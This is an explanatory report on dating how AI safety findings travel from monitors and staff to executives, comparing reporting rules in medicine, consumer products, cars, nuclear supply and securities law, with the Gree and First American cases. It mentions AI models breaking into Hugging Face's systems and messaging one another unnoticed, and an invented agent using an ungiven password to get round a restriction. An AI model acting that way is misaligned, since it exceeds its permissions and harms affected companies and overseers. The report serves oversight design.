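# Recording when safety findings reach the leaders of AI companies

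## The dates between a finding and a decision

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their models for dangerous abilities, monitor what the models do inside the company, and ask employees to report behaviour that worries them. The first people to see the results are mostly researchers, engineers and analysts. The company's leaders, meaning its executives and board directors, decide whether to halt a training run, delay a release or approve a letter to a regulator. Safety information takes time to reach them, and a dated record shows who had it at each point and what they did with it.

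People are most interested in such records after something has gone wrong, when investigators, journalists and shareholders ask when the company knew. An engineer may have noticed a strange line in a log in March, her manager may have understood it in April, and the chief executive may have heard of it in June. It is then true both that the company knew in March and that its leadership learned of it in June, and each side in a dispute will choose the date that suits its case. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Metz and Stone later wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI "knew as far back as late May" that models were getting onto the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one internal team observed this in May, but the leaders who handled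 a related security incident in early July did not see what the models' messages to one another meant. The law also sets a date from which it treats a company as aware, and that date may differ from the day any leader learned of the finding.

### The people inside "the company"

Evaluation staff design and run tests of what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. Some work for the AI company and others for outside organisations. They are usually the first to see a worrying result and the best placed to explain it, but someone else decides whether to delay the model.

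On-call responders take turns answering automatic alerts at any hour, and they quickly judge whether each is a false alarm, a fault or something to report to a superior. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) models a generic AI developer based on public documents. At this developer, one AI system monitors the sessions of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) and flags some for review. A second stage discards most of the flagged sessions, and a small team reads only tens of cases a week. That team can escalate a case to someone with more authority.

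The security chief, often called the chief information security officer, is responsible for protecting the company's systems, so an alert that looks like a break-in would naturally go to them first. Misbehaviour by the company's own model is less familiar. OpenAI has acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit the usual safety or security categories, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams.

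Executives control money, schedules and releases, but their titles are a poor guide to who decides what. In DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, OpenAI employees said that the president and the chief information security officer made many of the day-to-day security decisions and that the chief executive was not closely involved. An entry that reads "leadership informed" is therefore almost worthless without a name. A name doesn't settle everything, though. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a single senior employee who receives evaluators' findings may have reasons to play them down, or too little authority with the board to get them acted on.

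The board of directors oversees the executives but sees much less of the daily work than they do. It may hand safety matters to a committee. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee on the board of its foundation. A Safety Advisory Group below it, made up of staff from across the company, makes recommendations to the leadership.

### Seven dates

A full record of one piece of safety information includes seven dates. The table lists them for an invented case in which an AI agent being tested uses a password nobody gave it.

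| Date | What it marks | Invented case | Days since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The behaviour occurs, or the test runs | 3 March: the agent uses the password | – |
| First detection | A monitor flags it or a person notices it | 5 March: a monitor flags the session | 2 |
| Recognition | A person concludes that it matters for safety | 11 March: a researcher writes that the agent got round a restriction | 6 |
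| Escalation | Someone sends it to a person with more authority | 12 March: she emails a summary to the chief executive | 1 |
| Receipt | A named leader has the information | 20 March: the chief executive reads the summary | 8 |
| Decision | The leader acts, or chooses not to | 24 March: the chief executive suspends the tests | 4 |
| Outside notice | The company tells a regulator, an affected party or the public | 2 April: the company tells the owner of the password | 9 |

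Whether this company knew by 10 March depends on what counts as knowing. A monitor had flagged the session by then, but no person had understood it. By 15 March a researcher had understood it and emailed the chief executive, who had not read the email.

Public health has the closest existing model for such a record. Its "7-1-7" target asks health services to detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify a public health authority within one day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within seven days of notification. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) defines the detection date as the date any source or system first records the event, and the notification date as the date a report first reaches an authority responsible for action.

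The public health definition of detection needs changing before an AI developer can use it. A clinic records an illness because somebody has looked at a patient, but a developer's computers can record everything an agent does within moments, whether or not anyone ever looks. Storage in a log should not count as detection, because a company would then get a perfect score for detecting behaviour that no one noticed. For the same reason, recognition should have its own date, which it does not have in the 7-1-7 scheme.

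It is also easy to record escalation and receipt as one date, because the sender naturally thinks of a sent message as delivered. The decision date tends to stay blank when a leader leaves a matter unresolved. A blank could mean that nobody decided or that nobody recorded the decision, so the record should state which.

In South Sudan, outbreak records were more likely to lack the later dates. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* describes a review of nine outbreaks from before the country adopted the target in August 2023. Seven had a detection date, three had a notification date and two had a response date. Of nine outbreaks after adoption, eight had a notification date and seven had a response date. The samples are tiny, and fresher memories may explain part of the improvement, since the earlier outbreaks went back as far as 2013. Still, a standard form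 with a field for each date would be easy to try.

### Lags

A lag is the time between two of the seven dates. The whole delay, from the event (*t*₁) to outside notice (*t*₇), is *t*₇ − *t*₁, which equals the sum of the six lags between consecutive dates. In the invented case, the delay is 2 + 6 + 1 + 8 + 4 + 9 = 30 days.

The separate delays are more useful to know than the total because they have different causes. A long gap between event and detection points to slow monitoring. Between detection and recognition, the most likely cause is that somebody mistook the alert for a glitch, or that nobody with the right knowledge looked at it. A delay between recognition and escalation suggests that staff did not know whom to tell or were reluctant to tell them, and one between escalation and receipt suggests that the message got stuck with a manager or in an inbox. After receipt, the leader is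 responsible for any delay. Better monitoring software would have saved the invented company two days at most, while a rule that somebody must telephone the chief executive could have saved eight.

Evidence from outbreaks supports measuring each stage separately. Bochner and colleagues reviewed 41 public health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Health services met the detection target in 54% of them, the notification target in 71% and the response target in 49%, but met all three in only 27%. Of the obstacles to detection, 61% arose in clinics or communities, and the most common was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Obstacles to notification arose most often at the district or state level. Officials chose these events partly because data existed for them, so the percentages are not representative of outbreaks in general.

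*Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers a larger set, 1,435 events in Thailand from January 2024 to June 2025. Notification was the weakest stage overall, on time in 73% of cases against 85% for detection. For dangerous communicable diseases the order was reversed, with detection on time in 71% of cases and notification in 95%. A health ministry that looked only at the overall figures would have tried to fix the wrong stage for these diseases. No comparable set of lags is public for AI developers. It is plausible that their weakest stage also varies with the type of event, but this is a guess.

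A long lag is a reason to ask questions, but it proves little by itself. A company that takes four days to decide after receiving a finding might be dithering, or it might be checking that the monitor was right. Some lags are negative, because a responder may escalate an alert at once and work out what it means later, which is good practice, or because a victim may notice an intrusion before the developer does. Missing dates also distort the lags. Where Bochner and colleagues lacked a date for one of the response actions, they used the latest date they had, a sensible convention that can make a response look faster than it was but never slower.

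### Findings, incidents and warnings

The record contains three kinds of information. A finding is a result or observation that bears on whether an AI system is safe, such as a test score or unexpected behaviour in a log. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what it was allowed to do. A warning is a person's statement that a risk exists or that nobody is handling it. One problem can appear as all three. For example, a test shows that a model is good at finding passwords, an engineer writes that the test environment has gaps, and a month later an agent exploits one of those gaps.

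Researchers classify safety findings in slightly different ways. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) separates "issues", which are hazardous conditions in a system, from incidents. It divides incidents into harm events and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also groups near misses with incidents and lists test results separately. Near misses are worth including because there are so many of them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

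Incidents are the easiest to date because computers timestamp what an agent does, and an outside victim may have logs too. Findings are a little harder. The date of the test is clear, but the ability it revealed is older, so the event date for a finding is the date on which somebody could first have seen it. Outsiders can rarely check that date. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes a "detection asymmetry" in which the signs of most types of AI incident are visible almost only to the developer before harm occurs, and the developer also has the least institutional incentive to report them.

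Warnings are the hardest to assign dates to. A warning often concerns a condition that may have existed for months rather than a single event. People often give warnings aloud and over several meetings, starting with a doubt and later making a firmer objection, so it is unclear which one to date the warning from. The recognition date is even harder to establish, because people often dispute whether the statement counted as a safety warning at all. DT Next gives an example in which two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that monitoring of the newest models during testing was inadequate, and the executives answered that the tests had to move ahead as fast as possible. An executive can honestly remember an exchange like that as an argument about the schedule. The emails record when the warning was sent, and the reply shows that somebody read them, but most warnings leave less evidence.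 In the public documents that Carlucci and colleagues studied, employees have channels for reporting a model's worrying behaviour, but the documents specify no way for employees to learn that anyone has received their reports.

Hindsight makes this worse. After an incident, people search old messages for anything that resembles a prediction, and they read warnings into remarks that nobody took that way at the time.

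### What the record is for

A dated record can speed up decisions, since a leader or a deputy can see that an item has waited eight days and ask why. With enough entries, a company can also learn at which stage its information usually stalls. The record also allows accountability, because it links a named person to a piece of information on a given day.

These purposes conflict, especially learning and accountability. Wei and Heim looked at incident reporting in nine American industries and concluded that systems serving both are rare, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. People report mistakes more freely when nobody will punish them. Aviation's voluntary system has collected more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes identities from the reports, and the aviation regulator cannot use them for enforcement,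 with certain exceptions. Firms may also deliberately keep fewer incident documents if they expect them to appear in court, as Wei and Heim note from earlier research on cybersecurity.

Speed conflicts with accountability in a similar way. Someone who escalates a finding quickly has to write before the facts are in. If the note may later serve as proof of what they knew, they have a reason to wait or to call a lawyer first. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for incident reports, in which reporters mark each input as known, estimated or unknown and link later corrections to the first report. That protects an honest early guess, but it does less to stop a manager whose bonus depends on short lags from recording a later recognition date to make the gap before escalation look shorter.

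Wei and Heim suggest that each goal may need its own system. A developer's internal record can only partly separate the goals. Aviation reports can leave out the pilot's name and lose little, because the lesson is in what happened to the aircraft. In a developer's record, the lesson is often in who had the information and when. If the leader's name is removed from a receipt date, the record no longer shows whether the person who could have stopped the tests had heard about them. When the aviation model was copied for American railways, again with confidential reports and a system run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

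## When a company is treated as knowing what its staff know

In the invented case of the AI agent and the password, a court or regulator asking when the company knew would usually start from 11 March, the day the researcher understood what the agent had done. A company can know things only through people, so the law treats it as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs. Lawyers call this imputed knowledge.

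Without attribution, a company could avoid being treated as knowing about a problem by keeping bad news from its executives. But the law attributes an employee's knowledge only to the company. The chief executive is not treated as knowing on 11 March what the researcher knows, and a prosecutor who wants to punish the chief executive personally normally has to prove what that person knew. A company can therefore miss a reporting deadline before any of its leaders has heard of the problem.

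### Ways of attributing knowledge

The best-known American ruling on the subject is *United States v. Bank of New England* (Bownes, 1987), a federal appeals court decision about unreported cash withdrawals. In the 1980s US banks had 15 days to report any cash transaction above $10,000. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, made 31 withdrawals at one branch. Each time he handed a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of the withdrawals until May 1985, after it had received a grand jury subpoena. A jury convicted the bank of 31 offences, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

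The jury had to decide whether the bank knew that such withdrawals were reportable. The trial judge told jurors that if any employee knew this in the course of the job, the bank knew it too. Seniority made no difference, and much of the evidence was about tellers. One of them testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". If an accountant at the AI company heard about the agent from a friend at a party, the law probably would not treat the company as knowing about it, because the accountant learned of it in private life.

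The judge also let jurors infer knowledge if a defendant had consciously avoided learning about the reporting rules, which is known as wilful blindness. If a manager at an AI developer suspected that a batch of flagged sessions contained something reportable and told the team not to open it, not having read the sessions would be a poor defence.

Constructive knowledge goes further. It covers whatever a company would have found out by taking reasonable care, even if nobody avoided finding out on purpose. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods, uses this test. Under its regulation *Imputed knowledge* (Code of Federal Regulations, 16 CFR § 1115.11, 2011), the CPSC deems a firm to know what a reasonable person in its position would know, including what the firm would have learned from a "reasonably expeditious investigation".

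In the password case the monitor is software, so its flag on 5 March probably doesn't count as anyone's knowledge. But if a careful company would have had someone read and understand the flag the next day, the constructive date is 6 March, five days before the researcher's. That date is also easier to dispute, because it depends on how fast a careful AI developer reads flagged sessions, which courts have rarely had to consider.

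### Collective knowledge

The most contested part of the judge's instructions let jurors add employees' knowledge together. If three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, and together they knew all of it, the bank counted as knowing the whole rule even if no single employee did.

Suppose that in the password case an engineer learned on 6 March that the agent had logged in to a customer's account, and a colleague learned on 9 March that nobody had given it a password. Neither had reason to be alarmed. Under ordinary imputation, the company knew on 11 March, when the researcher put the facts together. Under the collective doctrine, it knew on 9 March, when the colleague learned the second fact. The collective date can be earlier than the ordinary one but never later, because an employee who knows all the facts knows each of them.

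The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it for negligence, in effect for having a poor communications network. Bownes disagreed. He reasoned that large companies divide their work and knowledge into small parts, and should not be able to plead innocence because no single employee held all the parts. His argument has some force, since a company chooses how to divide its work. The bank also had a point, because the offence required wilfulness, and poor internal communication is not wilful in itself. The trial judge had addressed this in a separate instruction, which allowed jurors to find wilfulness only if an employee had wilfully failed to file or the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

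The case tested the doctrine only weakly, because there was plenty of evidence that individual employees knew the whole rule. In May 1983 a memo had instructed every branch manager and head teller to report multiple transactions totalling more than $10,000 in a day. An auditor had discussed the duty with both head tellers. On 7 August 1984 law enforcement officers told the bank that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had eight days to report his withdrawal of 31 July on time, but did not. Bownes allowed jurors to treat this later conduct as evidence of the bank's attitude during the period of the charges. Even so, the jury convicted only the bank, acquitting McDonough and clearing both head tellers of aiding the offences.

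Other courts have refused to follow the doctrine. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington threw out a fraud verdict against the contractor Science Applications International Corporation because the trial judge had given a collective knowledge instruction. The court objected that jurors could combine innocent facts known to employees who had never been in contact and conclude that the company knew its claims were false. That case arose under a civil fraud statute with its own definition of knowledge, so Bownes's ruling still stands in his own court. Courts hearing securities-fraud cases have also often required that at least one person at the company had the guilty state of mind.

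The objection seems strongest where a law punishes intent. A reporting deadline is different because its purpose is to get information to a regulator, and a company that cannot connect what its teams know is dangerous even if nobody meant harm. Still, a developer cannot record the date of collective knowledge as it happens, because nobody notices it at the time. Investigators can only reconstruct it later from the records of several teams.

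### Clocks that start with awareness

A regulator cannot wait for a trial to determine when a company knew about a problem. Safety rules therefore define in advance when a company counts as aware, and the reporting deadline runs from that point.

The rule for medical devices is among the strictest about whose knowledge counts as the company's. Under *21 C.F.R. Subpart A* of the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer becomes aware of a reportable event when any of its employees has information that would "reasonably suggest" one has occurred. The manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to report it to the Food and Drug Administration, whatever the source of the information, according to *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* in the eCFR, the online text of the rule.

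eCFR's *§ 803.53* sets a shorter deadline when the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The company has five working days, counted from the day after it becomes aware that such action is necessary. Awareness here depends on more senior or specialised people, namely managers of regulatory, scientific or technical staff and employees whose duties relate to collecting and reporting adverse events. The division makes sense, because a repair technician can recognise an injury but may not be able to tell that the whole product line needs fixing. Managers and specialists may learn this from a trend across many reports, none of which looked urgent alone.

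Hospitals and clinics have their own version of the rule, in which awareness begins when medical staff obtain the information. Some have looked for a later date. ECRI's *Medical Device Reporting in Ambulatory Care*, guidance from a patient-safety organisation, describes two dates from which a clinic might count its 10-day deadline. One is the day its reporting manager receives an internal report, and the other is the day it learns the result of an investigation into whether the device was to blame. A clinic that counts from the end of the investigation can postpone its deadline by investigating slowly, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires only a reasonable suggestion that the device was to blame.

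The European Medicines Agency's guidance on good pharmacovigilance practices (pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for side effects) counts a company's reporting deadline from "day zero". This is the day any of the company's personnel, including sales representatives and contractors, receives the minimum information for a valid report: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. The company then has 15 days to report a serious reaction and 90 days to report a non-serious one, even if nobody has concluded that the medicine caused it. Day zero is also fairly easy to check afterwards, since an auditor can see whether the first message contained all four items.

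American rules for consumer products come closest to setting a deadline for passing safety information up within a company. Under *Time computations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, the Consumer Product Safety Commission is to treat a firm as having any safety information received by an employee "capable of appreciating the significance of the information". The information should ordinarily reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting within five days. The firm must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product is dangerous. If the information is not clearly reportable, the firm may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 days. Weekends and holidays do not count in any of these periods.

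A company does not get three more weeks to report a problem because an email about it sat in a manager's inbox for three weeks. The CPSC will assume that the information reached the chief executive or compliance officer within five days unless the circumstances were unusual. However, the rule does not prove that the chief executive read anything, and a firm can comply by sending everything to a compliance officer. The CPSC also tells firms not to wait until they are certain that a product is dangerous before reporting it.

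Personal data breaches have the second-shortest fixed deadline here, after the 24 hours for consumer products, but it is less clear when the clock starts. Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that controls personal data has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the regulator. The European Data Protection Board, a body of national regulators, says in *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) that an organisation is aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. An alert from an intrusion detector might not meet that standard, but an engineer's confirmation that someone copied the customer database would.

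This standard could reward an organisation for not looking hard for breaches. To prevent this, the guidelines require measures that let the organisation establish immediately whether a breach has happened. Incomplete information is also no excuse for waiting, because the EDPB accepts notification in phases, with the missing facts to follow and reasons for any delay. JD Supra's *5 Key Takeaways*, a commentary on the board's worked examples, says organisations probably cannot delay notification until they finish their risk assessment.

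### Clocks that start with a conclusion

In car safety, by contrast, the deadline for reporting a defect runs from when the defect "has been determined to be safety related". The carmaker then has five working days to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), under *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. The duty to notify owners also depends on the carmaker making that determination or filing the report, under *Notification pursuant to a manufacturer's decision*, in the same code.

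The five-day deadline is strict, but the rule sets no fixed time limit for reaching the determination that starts it. A carmaker that has received forty complaints about stalling engines can commission another test, ask the supplier for data, or send the question to a committee that meets next month. Each step may be sensible, but it also postpones the report, the recall and the cost of both. The more seriously engineers take the problem, the more the company gains from delay. A company that reaches a determination quickly must report within five days, while a slower competitor with the same complaints is not yet late. The usual example of what can result is General Motors' faulty ignition switch, which employees had known about for years before the company recalled the cars.

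In March 1971 the truck maker International Harvester asked NHTSA to allow 15 days after the determination instead of five, as Carter (1971) records in *FMVSR Interpretation*, the agency's reply. The limit is still five days. Ten extra days would have mattered much less than the months a company can spend before making that determination.

There is a case for the car rule. Carmakers receive many complaints, most of them unrelated to a defect, and a regulator that received a formal defect report for each would struggle to find the serious ones. A determination also gives NHTSA a named defect, a list of vehicles and usually a cause, which it can use at once. Reports that arrive within days of the first complaint contain less information and are more often wrong.

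In cases against General Motors in the 1980s, a federal court in Washington narrowed the loophole. It held that a manufacturer cannot escape its duties by declining to reach a conclusion, and that the duties arise when it should have determined that the defect existed. NHTSA can also make that determination itself. Both remedies depend on someone outside the company learning what the engineers knew, which generally happens long after a report would have helped.

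### One report under three rules

An invented example shows how far apart the dates can be. On Monday 2 March 2026, a service technician reads an email from a customer whose rechargeable battery pack caught fire and badly burned her hand. The technician understands that the pack may be faulty. The email reaches the manager for regulatory affairs on Monday 16 March. She compares it with two earlier complaints and sees that the company must replace the packs to prevent substantial harm to public health. On Thursday 30 April, an internal committee formally concludes that the packs have a safety defect.

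The table applies each rule to these facts, as though the pack powered a medical pump, a vacuum cleaner or a car.

| Rule | What the deadline runs from | Last day to report | Days after 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device, ordinary report | 2 March: an employee is aware | 1 April | 30 |
| Device, urgent report | 16 March: a manager knows that action is needed | 23 March | 21 |
| Consumer product, danger clear at once | 9 March: five working days for the email to reach the responsible person | 10 March | 8 |
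| Consumer product, investigation needed | 23 March: ten more working days to investigate | 24 March | 22 |
| Car | 30 April: the committee's conclusion | 7 May | 66 |

The consumer-product dates assume that the company may use all of each normal period. If the email was obviously reportable and the technician could have passed it on the same afternoon, the CPSC might well expect a report before 10 March.

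If the committee postpones its meeting by four weeks, to 28 May, the last day under the car rule moves to 4 June, 94 days after the technician read the email. The other deadlines do not change. If the email instead takes until May to reach the manager, the ordinary device deadline and both consumer-product deadlines still do not change, but the urgent device deadline moves because it depends on what a manager or specialist knows. A device maker could therefore postpone the urgent deadline by keeping its managers uninformed, although the ordinary 30-day report would still be due on 1 April.

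### The Gree dehumidifiers

In 2023 a jury convicted two executives of Gree USA, chief executive Charley Loh and chief administrative officer Simon Chu, of failing to report a dangerous product under the Consumer Product Safety Act. No jury had convicted a corporate executive of this before. Gree USA sold dehumidifiers made by its Chinese parent, Gree Zhuhai, and some of them caught fire.

Gree's *Statement of Facts* (2021) gives the fullest set of dates. Three Gree companies accepted it as true in a settlement with prosecutors, to which Loh and Chu were not parties.

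| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 July 2012 | Gree USA's chief executive sees a video of a burning dehumidifier and emails it to a manager at Gree's Hong Kong subsidiary, who forwards it to the parent's chief engineer |
| 4 September | The chief executive writes that units tested in the warehouse burned and that he plans to tell the CPSC |
| 10 September | He warns the parent's chairperson by email that withholding such information can lead to prosecution |
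| 19 September | At a recorded meeting, the Hong Kong manager describes two defects and asks for a delay of six to nine months before any recall |
| 6 November | The chief executive receives an independent laboratory's report of extreme overheating |
| End of November | He tells a second Hong Kong manager that a lawyer has advised him to report the fires immediately |
| 23 January 2013 | A Gree USA officer writes that the insurer suggests reporting and recalling the product |
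| 14 March | The companies first report to the CPSC, without mentioning the two defects |
| 12 September | The parent and the CPSC announce a recall of 2.2 million dehumidifiers |

The companies accepted that they had reportable information by 19 September 2012, and they first reported it 176 days later. The Justice Department's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024), which argues for a long sentence, says Loh knew earlier, by July, that some of the machines could catch fire and had by then warned that the company should recall them. The verdict is consistent with either date. The report was more than three months late even if the delay is counted from the lawyer's advice at the end of November, so the case is little guide to how a court would treat a delay of a week or two.

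The delay harmed people. According to the Justice Department, one customer bought a dehumidifier on 28 October 2012, more than five weeks after the recorded meeting. It set the house on fire on 12 December. The monthly figures in the companies' statement add up to at least 87,000 defective machines that Gree USA sold to retailers from September 2012 to April 2013.

On 16 November 2023 the jury found Loh and Chu guilty of conspiring to defraud the CPSC and of failing to report, but acquitted them of wire fraud. Prosecutors asked for ten years each. On 16 June 2025 Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and a $12,000 fine, and Chu to 38 months and $5,000, according to the Justice Department's *Corporate Executives Sentenced to Federal Prison for Failing to Report Defective Dehumidifiers*. Both also received three years of supervised release and appealed, according to Cooley's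 *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025). Gree USA had earlier pleaded guilty and been fined $500,000 as part of a $91 million settlement with the three companies.

Such prosecutions are still rare. The next company to plead guilty to the offence was Royal Sovereign, an importer of portable air conditioners, in August 2025, as Morrison Foerster reported in *Air Conditioner Recall Leads to Second-Ever Corporate Criminal CPSA Resolution* (2025). The company had stopped selling the product in 2014 and recalled it in 2021. It agreed to a civil penalty of $16.025 million and was also sentenced to a criminal fine of $8 million, according to Peters & Peters' *Royal Sovereign International Inc. fined for wilfully failing to report* (2026).

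In the Gree case, the chief executive's warnings became some of the best evidence of what he knew. He had told his superiors that the machines burned, that the law required a report and that silence could be a crime. After the September meeting he wrote that Gree USA's officers had decided to report, but they did not. He had also offered on 5 September to handle the reporting if the parent would pay all future costs, which makes it harder to see him simply as a subordinate who was ignored. He still had his own duty after warning his superiors, because the Act also binds individual directors, officers and agents.

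Loh's lawyer, Richard Steingard, argued that the Chinese parent had pressed his client to delay and was then punished lightly. A prosecutor replied that it was practically impossible to prosecute people living in China, as Courthouse News reported in *California executives sent to prison for selling dangerous dehumidifiers* (2025). The Gree statement supports Steingard's claim about the pressure, and it also shows how much harder it is to establish when someone at the top knew. The parent's chairperson did not answer the emails of 10 and 28 September that described the defects, so it is unclear when she received them. The earliest firm evidence that she knew is from 19 October, when a Gree USA sales representative discussed the defects with her in person and she said she would send a new manager to deal with them.

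## Rules that require a named senior person to be told

Deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of a problem run whether or not any leader knows, so they do little to establish when someone like Gree's chairperson was told. Other laws specify which senior people a company must tell and sometimes how soon. In one American industry, the deadline for telling the regulator starts on the day the designated senior person receives the information.

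### Nuclear suppliers

A nuclear power station contains many valves, pumps and cables that its operator did not make, and the supplier may be the first to learn that a batch is faulty. Under a 1974 statute, a director or responsible officer of a supplier who obtains information reasonably indicating a dangerous defect must immediately notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants. The NRC's regulation, 10 CFR Part 21, sets out how the information reaches that director or officer. eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (2026) contains the text as it stood in June 2026.

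A deviation is a departure from the technical requirements in the contract for the part. It becomes a defect if an evaluation shows that it could create a "substantial safety hazard", meaning a loss of safety function that greatly reduces the protection of the public. A responsible officer is the president, a vice-president or anyone else with executive authority over the work. Discovery happens when someone completes the document that first identifies the deviation as a possible hazard, which can be some time after an employee notices the problem.

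Suppose an inspector at a valve maker notices on Monday 23 February 2026 that a batch of valves contains the wrong steel, and finishes writing this up on Thursday 5 March. If everyone then takes the longest time Part 21 allows, the dates are as follows.

| Step | Limit in Part 21 | Latest date | Days since the inspector noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspector notices the wrong steel | – | 23 February | 0 |
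| Discovery: the inspector completes the document | No limit | 5 March | 10 |
| Engineers finish evaluating the deviation | 60 days after discovery | 4 May | 70 |
| The company informs a director or responsible officer | 5 working days after the evaluation | 11 May | 77 |
| The officer notifies the NRC by fax or telephone | 2 days after the officer receives the information | 13 May | 79 |
| The officer sends the NRC a written report | 30 days after the officer receives the information | 10 June | 107 |

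If the engineers need more than 60 days, the company must send the NRC an interim report by 4 May that describes the deviation and gives the date the evaluation will end. If a supplier concludes that it lacks the ability to do the evaluation, it must tell its customers within five working days so that they can do it.

Part 21's interim report avoids much of the problem with the car-safety rule, under which a carmaker can keep postponing the determination that starts its deadline. A valve maker can also take a long time to decide, but by the sixtieth day the NRC knows which part the company is worried about. However, Part 21 sets no fixed limit on the time between the inspector noticing the steel and completing the document, so a company that discourages its inspectors from writing things down can delay every later date. A medical device maker cannot do this, because its 30 days start when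 any employee becomes aware of the problem.

The NRC's deadline starts when the officer receives the information, so the company needs that date to work out when its report is due and has a reason to record it at the time. The written report must also give the date on which the information "was obtained". The regulation does not specify whether this means obtained by the officer or by the inspector, and in the valve example those dates are 77 days apart.

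A deadline that runs from receipt also gives officers a reason to hear bad news late, and the personal penalty adds to it. A director or responsible officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC faces a civil penalty, unless the agency's separate rules on deliberate misconduct already cover that person, and wilful violations can be crimes. The officer may authorise somebody else to contact the NRC but remains responsible. However, an officer who has never heard about the valves has not knowingly failed to report them. Part 21 limits this advantage by requiring the company to have procedures that get the result of the evaluation to an officer within five working days.

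Companies must keep their evaluations of all deviations for at least five years, including those where they decided nothing was wrong. These records help an investigator see which cases a company chose not to escalate. NRC inspectors may examine the files. Each company must also post the regulation and its own procedures where staff can see them or, if that is impractical, a notice naming the person who takes reports.

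The numbers may change because a 2025 executive order required the NRC to overhaul its rules. In March 2026, officials said they were on target to meet the 23 November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The Health Physics Society's list of the planned changes (HPS, 2026) includes Part 21 among the parts affected by a proposal on very small reactors.

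### Disclosure controls

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a broader rule, with no fixed number of days, for companies with shares on an American stock exchange. Rule 13a-15 requires them to maintain "disclosure controls and procedures", the internal arrangements for gathering what they must tell investors. Under the eCFR definition, these arrangements must get the information to management, including the chief executive and the finance chief, in time to decide what to disclose. Management must also evaluate the arrangements every quarter, with those two officers taking part (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011).

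The rule covers only information that the company must disclose to investors. The engineering department does not have to pass on a near miss that would not matter to investors, even one that would worry a safety regulator.

### First American

In 2021 the SEC applied the rule to a security flaw that staff had found but executives had not heard about. First American Financial, a title insurer, used an application called EaglePro to send customers links to images of property documents. A defect introduced in 2014 let anyone open other people's documents by changing the digits in a link. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the SEC's order in *SEC Charges Issuer for Inadequate Cybersecurity Disclosure Controls* (2021).

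Security staff found the flaw in a test that ran from December 2018 to January 2019, and finished a report about it on 11 January. They rated it medium risk, so company policy required a fix within 45 days. Somebody then entered it in the tracking system as low risk, apparently by mistake, and the limit became 90 days. The company missed that limit too. Policy called for a request to the chief information security officer to waive the deadline or accept the risk, which would have told an executive about the flaw, but nobody made one.

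On the morning of Friday 24 May 2019, a journalist told First American about the flaw, which had exposed more than 800 million images, some of them containing social security numbers. The company gave the press a statement that evening. On 28 May it filed a Form 8-K, which American companies use to report important events between their regular reports. HSF Kramer's *The SEC's continued focus on cybersecurity enforcement* (2021) reports that First American told the public it had learned of the flaw and "took immediate action". In a press release attached to the form, the company said there was no "preliminary indication of large-scale unauthorized access to customer information".

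The senior executives who approved these disclosures, including the chief executive and the finance chief, did not know that their own staff had described the flaw more than four months earlier. The chief information officer and the chief information security officer did know by 28 May, having learned of the January report in the days after the journalist's call. They then attended many meetings with the chief executive and the finance chief without mentioning it, according to Clifford Chance's *SEC Enforcement Action Against First American Underscores Importance of Accurate Disclosures* (2021).

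The SEC charged First American with failing to maintain disclosure controls, which did not require showing that anybody had lied. The company agreed to pay $487,616 without admitting or denying the findings. In the SEC's announcement of the settlement (2021), Kristina Littman, the head of its cyber unit, said that anything investors would care about has to be "reported up the corporate ladder" to the people who decide what the company discloses.

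In May, First American submitted the form on the next working day after the journalist's call (the Monday was a public holiday), so speed was not the problem. A short external deadline would not have got the January report to the chief executive, and might have left even less time for someone to mention it. A log entry on 27 May reading "executives informed" could have been true but misleading, because the executives who knew were not the ones approving the statement. A receipt entry therefore has to name the person who will make the decision.

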